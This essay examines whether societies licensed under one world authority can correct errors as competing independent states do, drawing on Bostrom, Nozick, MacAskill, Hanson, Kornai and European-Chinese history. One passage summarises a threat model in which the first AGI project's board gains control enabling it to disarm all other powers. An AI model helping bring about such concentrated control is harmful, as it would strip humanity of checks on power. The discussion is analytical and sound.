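# Whether licensed diversity under one sovereign can correct errors as rivalry between states does

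## What is the dispute, and who takes part in it?

Some political philosophers and writers on the long-term future have proposed that humanity could live under one supreme authority and keep improving, as long as that authority let many different societies exist under it. Each society would try its own laws and customs, people would see which ones worked, and the better ones would spread. Critics reply that this kind of diversity lacks a feature of competition between independent states, which have no common superior to save a failing state or hold back a successful one. The dispute is over how much the absence of a superior matters, and whether anyone could reproduce its effects on purpose.

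In this dispute, the sovereign is the authority that licenses the different societies and could revoke the licence. Variants are the societies, institutions or policies being tested. Designed diversity means differences that a sovereign permits or arranges and could end. Real rivalry is competition between societies with no authority above them.

Proposals for a single world authority are much older than this worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts Dante's fourteenth-century argument that only a universal monarch could judge between quarrelling kings. Hobbes thought such a ruler unnecessary, because states already protect the industry of their subjects. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would turn into "a soulless despotism" and then lapse into anarchy, and he preferred a federation of free states. He objected to tyranny and to laws that weaken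 as a government extends its range, whereas the newer worry applies even to a mild and competent sovereign that likes variety.

### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the general form of such an order a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten, or a moral code that everyone had reason to obey and enforce. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton does not have to be uniform inside,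 and Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, where many people pursue their own goals.

On his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could stop arms races, or a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources being fought over. The drawback is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a world of many states, several processes limit the damage when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology spreads in from abroad, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution.

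Bostrom writes that these protections would not operate in a bad singleton, but adds in parentheses that a good one might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies" to reduce the hazard. Much of the dispute is about this suggestion. Emigration, borrowed technology and the force of example could all work between societies that a sovereign licenses, but invasion could not, and one society could overtake another only as far as the sovereign allowed.

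The question matters because some people expect a singleton to form. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than not. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and multinational bodies. He also points to technologies such as reliable lie detection that would make central control easier, though widespread cryptography might make it harder. He says a singleton might be permanently stable once formed.

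A more specific route is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. The project has to decide whose instructions its systems ultimately follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then quickly led to systems far more capable than any human, the board would control technology that could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. At least for a time, the board would decide what happened to the world.

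How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long the fast period lasts, how far one project can manage without outsiders, and who runs the project. A private company is the least likely candidate, because its own government could seize it. Rival states might force a single government to share by threatening war or withholding components needed to make chips, but a coalition of governments would be harder to pressure. The institute labels the note work in progress, and its central claim is only that nobody can rule the scenario out on present evidence.

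### Proposals for variety under one order

The most developed proposal predates all of this. At the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argues that utopia should be "a framework for utopias", in which people can found, join and leave communities of every kind and nobody may impose a vision of the good life on anyone else.

Nozick asks how anyone could discover the best society, supposing (falsely, he thinks) that one kind was best for all. People might use what he calls a design device. They would sit down, think out the best society, and pattern everything on that model. He thinks this is enormously unlikely to succeed, given how complicated people and their relationships are. A filter device instead begins with many candidates and eliminates most of them. Its builder needs less knowledge, because knowing some conditions that an acceptable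 society must not violate is enough. If the survivors also lead to better new candidates, and the filter becomes more selective as the candidates improve, the societies that remain after a long run should be very good.

In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by trying to live in them and leaving or modifying those they find defective. Some communities empty out, some struggle along or split, and others flourish and are imitated. Nozick insists that people must try out ideas for communities in practice, because a computer simulation would not show how they work. He also sees one advantage over biological evolution, because people keep records and can retry a pattern that an earlier generation rejected.

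A central authority still stops communities from invading one another, settles conflicts that they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. It is not allowed to make one community subsidise another. This rule is important to the critics' case because it prevents the sovereign from taxing thriving communities to prop up failing ones. Nozick's communities can therefore die, though only because their members leave. Nozick sets aside the question of what would keep the authority within these limits, saying that he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on checks and balances.

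The filter has its own weakness, which Bader brings out in *The framework for utopia*. On Bader's reconstruction, a community is utopian if it is stable, meaning that no member can think of another stable community they would rather belong to. But real people also stay because moving is expensive or because somebody prevents them from leaving. A community may therefore keep its members just because it is hard to leave, and departures reliably reveal failure only where people can afford to leave and are free to do so.

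The blogger Scott Alexander gave a similar idea a popular form in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). His thought experiment imagines a world of small and very different nations, where individuals seek out the one that best matches their beliefs. A global body, UniGov, can override the nations' sovereignty, but it has a very narrow mandate, which Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* summarises as making every society respect the right of exit. As in Nozick's framework, the sovereign protects people's freedom to leave and leaves the rest to their choices.

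William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) of value lock-in, a state in which the values that govern the future stop changing. If lock-in is going to happen anyway, he writes in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), people should push towards values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". One of his suggestions is the charter city, a city with its own laws inside a larger country. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) quotes him imagining Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist charter cities, to find out empirically which idea brings about the best society. Quillette's reviewer objects that people live in cities, and that treating them as laboratories goes against what centuries of democracy have taught about building institutions. Reason's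 *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that MacAskill pairs the experiments with free speech and "fairly free migration", which would let people leave unattractive societies for better ones.

MacAskill does not think that such a world would sustain itself. He argues that, without restraint, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. He concludes that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. His examples include an international norm or law to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust rules stop a company from dominating a market. He does not explicitly call for a world government, but such a law would need an enforcer stronger than the country it was restraining.

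MacAskill later called the condition he hopes to reach viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People could recognise a good viatopia without knowing the final destination. One version is the long reflection, an extended period of safety in which humanity debates what a good society would be. MacAskill's provisional list of conditions includes keeping a wide range of futures open, organising public deliberation so that better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

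Even sympathetic readers have noticed that variety and a right of exit may not be enough to produce improvement. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* complains that MacAskill is interested in cultural evolution but ignores the institutions that select among cultures and keep them plural. Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (2026), a self-published article that traces viatopia back to Nozick, warns that the project could end in "perpetual pluralism", in which different cultures persist indefinitely and no reflective process ever selects among them.

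### The critics' argument

The economist Robin Hanson goes further in his review of MacAskill's book, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, which separates two routes to lock-in. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world, or decentralised competition might eventually settle on whichever values are fittest. MacAskill wants civilisation to block the second route by building institutions strong enough to limit competition, but Hanson thinks such institutions open the first. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies that regulate competition than under competition itself. He endorses MacAskill's call for more experiments but objects to the power that would oversee them.

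Combined with Bostrom's list of the checks that operate between states, this objection yields an argument about designed diversity in general:

1. A civilisation corrects its errors only if its societies vary, failures come to light, failures disappear, and successes spread.
2. A sovereign that licenses many societies can supply the variation and can find out which societies are failing.
3. The sovereign has reason to stop failures from disappearing, because the people in them are its subjects and it has the means to rescue them.
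4. The sovereign has reason to stop successes from spreading, because a society that keeps growing may come to threaten its supremacy or the rules it has set for everyone.
5. Designed diversity therefore does not correct itself, and whatever correction takes place depends on the sovereign's choice.

Critics often sum this up by saying that designed diversity has no stakes, meaning that a variant has little to lose by failing or to gain by succeeding. Steps 3 and 4 have no counterpart among real rivals, since nobody there can act on such reasons.

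Bostrom's definition fits the argument closely. Control over taxation lets a singleton rescue failing societies, and the power to put down internal threats lets it stop a variant that is doing too well. But the definition establishes only that a singleton could do these things. Steps 3 and 4 are about a sovereign's reasons for doing them, and it might have better reasons not to, or be bound by a rule like Nozick's ban on forced subsidies. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid as large human bureaucracies. So the conclusion does not strictly follow, and the critics still need evidence that authorities with these powers usually end up using them. Step 1 is also open to doubt, because a failing society might correct its failure by copying a successful one, and so survive.

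Defenders of designed diversity have two main replies. One is that a designer could simulate selection by choosing a standard of performance and directing people and resources to the variants that meet it, without letting any society perish. The other is that real rivalry brings war and races to the bottom, in which competition drives everyone to a standard they would all prefer to avoid.

### Two meanings of "error"

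A society can err by failing to survive or grow, or by failing to be good. Participants in the debate often conflate these two kinds of error, and the two authors who disagree most directly mean different ones.

Hanson mostly means the first. He worries about cultural drift, his term for cultural change that selection no longer constrains, because it can lead a culture into habits it cannot sustain. MacAskill mostly means the second. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he says that higher fertility or faster economic growth does not make a society morally superior, and that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He wants the right values to guide the future, "rather than whichever happened to win out". Hanson doubts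 that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. He suspects that many people who want to regulate competition believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose, though he thinks MacAskill is less certain than most.

If a harsh society with a high birth rate gradually displaces a gentle neighbour whose population is shrinking, rivalry has corrected an error in the first sense but probably caused one in the second. Hanson and MacAskill could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the system had worked.

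The choice of meaning also changes what the numbered argument has to prove. If error means failure to survive, rivalry needs no judge, because a society's decline shows that it was failing. If error means failure to be good, somebody has to judge, and among real rivals no one's moral judgement settles who wins. To claim that rivalry corrects moral errors, critics therefore need a further premise, that the societies that win also tend to be better. Nozick's filter does not supply it. Departures measure whether people want to live in a place, by their own standards, and a community could pass that test for generations while its population shrank or while it treated outsiders badly.

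## Why might correcting errors require that losers disappear?

People correct many mistakes by noticing them and changing course, without anything having to disappear. The critics' argument for removing failures starts from mistakes that nobody can recognise.

### Selection without understanding

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian asked how an economy could arrive at good business practice if managers could not tell what good practice was. He objected that the usual assumption that firms maximise profit gives a manager no usable instruction under uncertainty. Every action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. If one plan offers a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of heavy loss, it makes no sense to ask which is "the maximum".

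He proposed looking at results instead. Firms that make profits survive, and "those who suffer losses disappear". Firms' reasons for what they do make no difference, nor does whether they could have done better. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors, as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

His main illustration leaves out intelligence. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Travellers on the other roads soon run out of fuel. Those who keep going may look wise, but they were lucky. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict that all the traffic will end up on that road. If someone moves the petrol, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed route.

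In a more realistic example, suppose wages rise and every employer in a survey says that he does not adjust his workforce in response. The economy may still move towards using less labour, because firms that rely heavily on labour now have higher costs and are more likely to fail. The remaining firms would then, on average, rely on it less.

In the Chicago example, the traffic shows which roads have petrol stations only because cars that run out of fuel stop. If a patrol refuelled them, cars would keep moving on every road, whether or not it had a station.

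Alchian thought that real firms copy whatever the visible successes have in common, rather than acting at random, and that imperfect copying sometimes produces an innovation. A failing firm can therefore save itself by adopting a rival's methods. But imitators have to see who is succeeding, and they can judge that from profits only if nobody subsidizes them. Alchian was more doubtful about firms learning by trial and error on their own. A firm must be able to tell whether each trial succeeded, and to reach the best position without passing through worse ones. He compared the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, "trial and error becomes survival or death", because a firm cannot compare one trial with the next.

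Survival can also result from luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its first winner is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A long-lived firm, or any other institution people admire for having lasted, may also have survived by luck, and nobody can rule that out without knowing how many started.

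Alchian wrote about firms, and the firms of one country operate under one sovereign. Selection works among them as long as the sovereign lets them fail. His argument supports removing failures, but it does not show that removal requires independent states.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson argues that selection used to discipline whole cultures in a similar way and no longer does. He makes the case at length in a 2024 Quillette essay and explains it step by step in Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

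Hanson first separates what individuals can vary from what a group has to share. An employee may write one kind of document in a new way if nobody minds, but some paperwork rules bind the entire company, and competition can improve those rules only if companies with different rules compete. Hanson thinks competition between groups matters more than people expect. He says that more of today's life descends from the many small species in fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rivers, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones. Asked how big the biological difference was, he called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers.

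For some norms, the group that shares them is nearly the whole world. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, for example, Hanson says that only Iran permits organ sales and that bioethicists elsewhere press it to stop.

Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space of possible ways of life. Cultures inside one region of this space thrive and multiply, and those outside it shrink. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the cultures also wander. The population of cultures keeps up with the region only if some are always inside it and outgrow the rest. Hanson names four conditions that decide whether this happens, and he thinks all four have worsened since about 1700.

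| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each of about a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, and one elite culture across them |
| Strength of selection | Famine, disease or war could finish a community that had weakened itself | Wealth, health and peace keep nearly every culture alive |
| Speed of outside change | World economy doubled in about a thousand years | World economy doubles in less than twenty years |
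| Speed of internal change | People mostly tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements try to change norms on purpose |

Governments caused much of the fall in the number of cultures. In the late nineteenth century, the French state turned village cultures into a nation by imposing a common language, standard measures and an integrated market, often against local wishes. Other states did the same. Over the following century, the elites of these nations became alike. Hanson says that ambitious young people everywhere now try to convince him they would fit into any international organisation.

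The fourth change began around 1900, when cultural leaders started to treat change as a goal. High schools and colleges brought young people together, and youth movements became a main channel for new norms. Hanson would welcome this if the movements chose their causes based on what would keep a society going, but he thinks they respond to other cues. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that modern societies increasingly state their goals in abstract terms, which suit a changing world but are harder to copy reliably.

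He infers that deep norms about marriage, children, work and schooling are decaying, while technology and business practice improve at record rates because individuals and firms can still vary them. His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects population to shrink, then the economy, then innovation, until insular groups with large families replace the present civilisation. The Amish, now about 400,000 people, have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate they would number about 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three, if their birth rate and the number who leave did not change.

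Hanson uses firms as his comparison. On The Jim Rutt Show, he says that company cultures change fast and usually for the worse, although managers have a lot of money at stake and can dismiss almost anyone. His host, Jim Rutt, who ran two corporate turnarounds, guesses that a third of such attempts succeed, and Hanson suspects the share is lower. Besley and Persson's model in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance* offers a reason for the difficulty, which is that an organisation's culture tends to hold it in its existing pattern and makes it less responsive to shocks. Hanson says industries improve anyway, mostly because good firms replace bad ones.

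Whole cultures tend to decay as firms do, but they have weaker leaders and almost never die. Hanson's one modern example of a culture dying is the Austrian empire, whose defeat in the First World War suppressed parts of its culture. In *Why Not Firm Youth Movements?* he points out that young people who dislike how a firm works can move to another or wait for new ones to appear, whereas the wider culture changes only if someone pushes for it.

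The world has nearly two hundred states and no superior above them, yet Hanson thinks selection among their cultures has almost stopped because the states are rich and at peace. If he is right, this also weakens part of the case against a singleton, because its critics cannot cite present-day states as the working alternative.

### Objections to the drift argument

Fertility is a poor test of a culture, because norms also spread when people adopt them. Rich countries with few births attract migrants, whose children often take up local ways, so a culture can gain members even when its existing members have small families. Hanson can answer that recruits have to be born somewhere, so recruitment cannot continue if birth rates fall everywhere.

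Hanson also uses fertility to measure how alike cultures have become. The Mormon church decided in the twentieth century to integrate its members into American society, and Hanson says that Mormon fertility now follows the national decline with a lag of about twenty years. He concludes that cultures stay different only if they are insular. This poses a difficulty for proposals such as MacAskill's that combine cultural experiments with fairly free migration, because migration lets people leave bad societies but also makes societies more alike.

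Another objection accepts Hanson's forecast but denies that it describes a malfunction. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as intended. Hanson fears losing things that his own culture values, such as open inquiry and liberality. He replied that this is his concern, and that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive. His reply makes the argument a warning to people who value the present civilisation. They have reason to want their own norms to survive, but not to welcome whichever norms survive best.

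The step from fewer people to less innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview with Ivan, notes that Hanson relies on a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that research institutions and formal education have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd is mistaken, probably because Boyd does not know the relevant economics, but accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going if it arrived soon enough.

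Hanson's broad use of the word "drift" is a separate problem. In its usual technical sense, drift is a change in how common variants are because of random sampling from a finite population (Gabora 2011). A village may lose a craft, for example, because the only two people who knew it happened to die young. Drift in this sense reduces variety in small, isolated populations, so it would have been strong in the peasant communities that Hanson thinks were well adapted. He uses the word for any change that comes neither from selection nor from a response that earlier selection built in. That includes deliberate campaigns, as well as trends that move in the same direction in dozens of countries, which chance would be unlikely to produce. Some of those trends may come from another kind of selection, in which ideas spread because they win their holders attention or status. Hanson calls the term tentative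 and is looking for a better one.

Drift is the change that other explanations don't account for, so the more they explain, the less drift there is. Norms about sex may have loosened because contraception removed a danger, which would be a sensible response to new conditions. People may also have learned that an old rule served no purpose. Hanson doubts this second explanation because he can rarely find the new fact they supposedly learned.

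Hanson's count of cultures also depends on judgement. When Ivan asked him for an index of variety, he said the difficulty was weighing the different dimensions. He disregards food, clothes and entertainment because they make little difference to survival. Someone who gave more weight to the differences between China, the Islamic world and the West would find a less uniform world, though probably still one with far fewer cultures than in 1700.

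### Can officials imitate competition?

Economists have had a similar dispute about factories. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every machine, nobody buys or sells machines, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, planners cannot tell which of two ways of making something uses up more of what people value.

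The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that officials could do without private owners by imitating a market. A central planning board would announce prices for machines and materials. Managers would have to choose the production method with the lowest average cost at those prices, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. By trial and error, it would find the prices that a competitive market would have reached.

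Mises answered in *Human Action* (1949) that people cannot "play speculation and investment", and compared Lange's managers to children playing at war or railways. Real investors put their own wealth at risk, and he thought this made them careful in a way that a rule could not. Mises considered running an existing factory by formula easy compared with deciding which factories to build, enlarge or abandon. In his view, capitalists made those decisions by moving their money.

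Defenders of Lange could point to large corporations, whose salaried managers handle other people's money. Mises answered that investors can take their capital away from those managers and put it elsewhere. In licensed societies, his objection applies mainly to the sovereign. The sovereign can give a local governor a bonus or dismiss him, but it decides where the resources go, and no outside investor can take money away from it if it chooses badly.

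Friedrich Hayek objected in *Socialist Calculation: The Competitive "Solution"* (1940) that Lange treated the cheapest method as a known fact, when businesspeople have to discover it again and again, sometimes almost daily. To confirm that a manager had minimised costs, the board would first have to work out the minimum itself. In his lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968), Hayek argued more generally that business competition is valuable because its results are unpredictable, just as nobody would hold a race if everyone knew beforehand who would win.

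Hayek's argument is weaker against designed diversity than against Lange's scheme, because a sovereign that lets societies write their own laws does not claim to know the best laws in advance and can learn from the results. Nozick rejected the single planned utopia for much the same reason. Mises's argument is harder to answer, because even a known failure goes uncorrected unless somebody has a reason to act on it.

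### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai had seen a state keep the firms it owned in business. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980) he introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that a higher authority will rescue a failing organisation. A budget constraint is hard if an organisation must cover its spending from its own income and assets or close. The state can soften the constraint with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or favourable official prices.

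The damage comes from the expectation of rescue, so it can occur even in years when the state rescues nobody. Managers who count on help worry less about costs and ask for more investment than they can use well. They also learn that time with officials may be worth more than time on the product. Kornai and his colleague Ágnes Matits examined the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that the government took so much from profitable firms and gave so much to unprofitable ones that a firm's earnings before taxes and subsidies had little relation to its earnings afterwards. This fits both of the critics' complaints, since firms lost little by failing and gained little by succeeding.

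A government does not have to be foolish or corrupt to end up here. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed why in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). In their model a funder cannot tell good projects from bad ones at the start. Take a bad project that has already cost 100. It yields 0 if the funder stops it now, and 70 if the funder puts in 50 more. The original 100 is gone in either case, so the funder compares only what comes next:

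- Stopping brings in nothing further.
- Rescue brings in 70 − 50 = 20.

Rescuing the project pays, but over its whole life it has turned 150 into 70, a loss of 80. A funder who had known this at the start would have refused it.

Applicants can work this out too. Suppose someone with a bad project gains if it is completed but suffers if the funder stops it halfway. If he expects the funder to stop it, he does not apply and the funder loses nothing, but if he expects a rescue, he applies. The funder would like to threaten to stop every bad project, but once someone has applied despite the threat, carrying it out costs the funder 20.

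The expectation of rescue can also deprive good projects of funding. Suppose that each good project costs 100 and returns 130, while each bad one loses 80. Eight good projects then gain 240, the same amount that three bad ones lose. If the expectation of rescue attracts more than three bad applicants for every eight good ones, the funder does better to support nobody.

Dewatripont and Maskin find that dispersed lenders can escape this trap without being any tougher. The final value of a rescued project depends on how carefully the first lender has monitored it. A large central lender supplies the extra 50 itself and keeps the whole 70, so it has good reason to monitor carefully. A small lender has no money left and must bring in a second lender, who must get back 50 from the proceeds. That leaves the first lender at most 20, so it monitors less and the project's expected value falls. If the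 value drops below 50, no second lender will join and the project ends. People with bad projects foresee this and don't seek funding. But dispersed lenders may also turn away slow projects that would have been worth the wait.

A world sovereign resembles the central lender, since it has the money to keep funding a failing society and would benefit from doing so. If it also cares about the people inside that society, stopping is even harder. But the model covers only a single decision by one funder. A sovereign that expects to license societies for centuries might accept the loss of 20 in an early case to persuade later applicants that it will not rescue them.

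### Bailouts of regional governments

Federal countries show how such attempts turn out, because their central governments often have the means and a motive to rescue a province. The political scientist Jonathan Rodden compared them in *Hamilton's Paradox* (2006). The American federal government took over the states' war debts in 1790, but Congress refused to do the same in the early 1840s, when several states defaulted after borrowing heavily for canals, railways and banks. Lenders learned not to expect a federal rescue, and many states wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

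Brazil's federal government repeatedly took over state debts between 1989 and the late 1990s. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1992 that the federation owed help to two heavily indebted states, Bremen and Saarland, which then received special payments for about a decade. The court rejected a similar claim from Berlin in 2006.

Rodden's cross-country study, *The Dilemma of Fiscal Federalism* (2002), finds large and persistent deficits where regional governments depend on money from the centre and are free to borrow. Budgets stay closer to balance where the centre restricts borrowing, or where regions have wide powers to tax and borrow. Lenders and voters reasonably hold the centre responsible for the debts of a region that depends on central grants, whereas a region that can raise its own taxes has another way to pay.

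This evidence supports the critics' suspicion that central authorities rescue failing members, but it also shows that whether they do so depends on the rules. A sovereign could more easily refuse help if it left each society its own tax base. But Bostrom's singleton has effective control over taxation, so it could later take back any tax base it granted, which makes its refusals harder to believe.

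The American states that defaulted cost their creditors money and damaged their own reputations, which led them to change their rules. None of the states disappeared. This is good evidence against the literal claim that losers must disappear for errors to be corrected, but it concerns borrowing, where an unpaid debt makes the failure visible. A harmful norm about family life may produce no comparable signal for generations.

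### Closing the institution and protecting its people

Defenders of designed diversity can reply that a sovereign could close a failed institution and still look after the people in it. Governments already do this with banks. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation protects insured depositors, often by moving their accounts to another bank, while shareholders usually lose their investment and senior managers their jobs. Although this protection gives insured depositors less reason to check whether their bank is sound, it allows the bank to close while most families keep their savings.

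The Dewatripont–Maskin example supports this reply. A bad applicant stays away because he expects to lose by applying, and he can lose even if the project continues. The funder could spend the extra 50, collect the 70, and dismiss the person who proposed the project. If dismissal is bad enough for him, the threat of it deters him at least as well as the threat of stopping the project. The sovereign would have to make this threat believable too, but dismissing a few officials is easier than abandoning a population.

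One of Hanson's own remedies would give leaders a stake in their group's success but let the group survive if they failed. *The End of Culture* sets aside a return to the harsh world of earlier centuries, and the division of humanity into insular units, as terrible or infeasible. Among other things, it suggests creating markets that estimate the future success of small groups, then rewarding a group's leaders when the estimate rises and dismissing them when it falls.

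The reply works best when the fault lies in something a government can abolish, such as a tax code or a central bank. Habits are harder to abolish because people take them along when they leave. *Selection pressures on company behaviour* (2018) suggests that a dysfunctional company culture can ruin one firm after another and still spread, since former employees bring it to their next jobs. In one of his turnarounds, Rutt replaced about 100 of the 110 original staff, but a few of the old bad habits were still there three years later, when the company employed some 400 people. He thinks the first newcomers had learned them from the people they were replacing.

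A sovereign that dissolved a failing society and resettled its members might spread the society's harmful norm to their new neighbours. The members might instead adopt their neighbours' ways, and the norm would then disappear without anyone dying. The outcome would depend largely on how many people moved together and how closed a community they formed.

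## Would a single sovereign veto the variants that succeed?

Competition also works by letting good institutions spread. A sovereign that had learned to close bad institutions could still hinder the spread of good ones. Critics suspect it would, because a thriving society may threaten the ruler or make the ruler's own arrangements look poor.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made an early version of this argument in his essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742). He thought nothing favoured learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states" that traded and dealt with one another. Such states try to outdo each other, but Hume put more weight on how small territories limit rulers and reputations.

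In a large state, he argued, each act of oppression affects one part of the country, and people far away hardly notice. Those who want to resist don't know whether anyone elsewhere would join them. In a small state, everyone hears of oppression at once. Reputations work in a similar way. The French embraced Descartes's philosophy, but thinkers in other nations, who had no wish to take instruction from the French, soon found its weak points. Newton's harshest critics were also foreigners. In China, by contrast, Confucius's authority spread throughout the empire because people shared one language and one law, and later generations were "not bold enough to dispute" what their ancestors had accepted.

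Hume also saw that dividing medieval Europe into many kingdoms was not enough to sustain rival philosophies. He described the Catholic Church as a single large state under one head, and he blamed it for leaving only Aristotle's philosophy in the schools.

### Europe's division and China's unity

Later historians turned Hume's remark into an explanation of why modern economic growth began in Europe. Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), treated Europe's competing states as insurance, since no single government's mistake could halt the whole continent. In a column for VoxEU, the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that nobody united Europe as the Mongols and the Ming united China, so European rulers had to compete for the best thinkers and craftsmen. He accepts that this system had substantial drawbacks.

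In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr's main mechanism is that original thinkers could move, so no ruler could control them. The Times Higher Education review of his book *A Culture of Growth* adds that courts competed to host the most famous of them. A thinker who could not leave might still send his work abroad. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence, and forbidden to publish, when a Dutch firm printed his *Two New Sciences* in Leiden in 1638.

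Mokyr thinks Europe's political division helped only because its scholars also formed one community, reading the same books and writing to one another. A thinker who changed countries kept his audience. Innovators in other societies were often isolated or dependent on one patron, frequently a monarch, according to an Independent Institute review of his book.

The historian Walter Scheidel makes the largest claim in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that the failure of a Roman-scale empire to return to Europe made the later breakthrough possible but did not guarantee it. The Roman Empire at its height ruled most of Europe's people, and no later state came close to that share for long. China broke up several times but was always reunified. Scheidel looks for moments when a small change in events might have restored a European empire, and finds few plausible ones.

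The comparison has weaknesses. India was divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. The Song dynasty (960–1279) reunited most of China, and its rule was one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history, although it also had powerful rivals to the north. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that China's richest region was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead because of coal and colonies. If he is right, Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the division showed much economic benefit.

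China's history offers some support for Hume, because its most varied period in philosophy, the Hundred Schools of Thought, coincided with the Warring States period. Crooked Timber notes the coincidence and concludes that the absence of empire favours a plurality of values. It adds that other conditions, such as an advanced division of labour, might produce the same plurality without constant war.

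### The Ming fleets and Columbus

The standard illustration, which Jared Diamond made famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), compares Ming China's voyages with Columbus's. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, which reached as far as East Africa with crews of more than 20,000. Then the court stopped the voyages, and nobody else in China could continue them on that scale. The king of Portugal refused Columbus's plan, and Columbus's brother tried England and France without success. Spain's experts advised against the plan, and Ferdinand and Isabella turned it down before agreeing in 1492.

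Historians doubt much of the Chinese half. Edward Dreyer argues in *Zheng He* (2007) that the fleets were meant to display Ming power and bring foreign rulers into the tribute system. They followed routes that merchants already knew, and they cost a great deal while the Mongols threatened the northern border. The court may have been ending a costly failure. Its ban on private overseas trade also predates the voyages, and merchants evaded it on a large scale until the court relaxed it in 1567.

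The European half is awkward too, because the experts who rejected Columbus were right. He put the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan at about 2,400 nautical miles, when it is more than four times that. His crews survived only because the Americas, which he didn't know existed, were in the way. Europe's many courts gave a hearing to a bad argument, and the result happened to benefit Spain but was catastrophic for the people already living in the Americas.

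Rivalry may also have changed a particular court's answer. In the traditional account, the royal official Luis de Santángel persuaded Isabella by pointing out that the expedition would cost little and that another ruler might otherwise collect the reward. An emperor without rivals would not have had that second reason.

### The arithmetic of many patrons

Simple probability shows why the number of authorities matters. Suppose that any one authority rejects a certain kind of good idea nine times out of ten. If ten authorities consider it independently, all of them reject it with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.35. So the chance that somebody admits the idea is:

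- with one authority, 1 − 0.9 = 10%
- with ten independent authorities, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The ten states are each no more willing to allow a variant than the single sovereign is. If fear of losing out to a neighbour made each state a little more willing, so that it refused only eight times in ten, the chance that at least one would allow the variant would rise to 89%.

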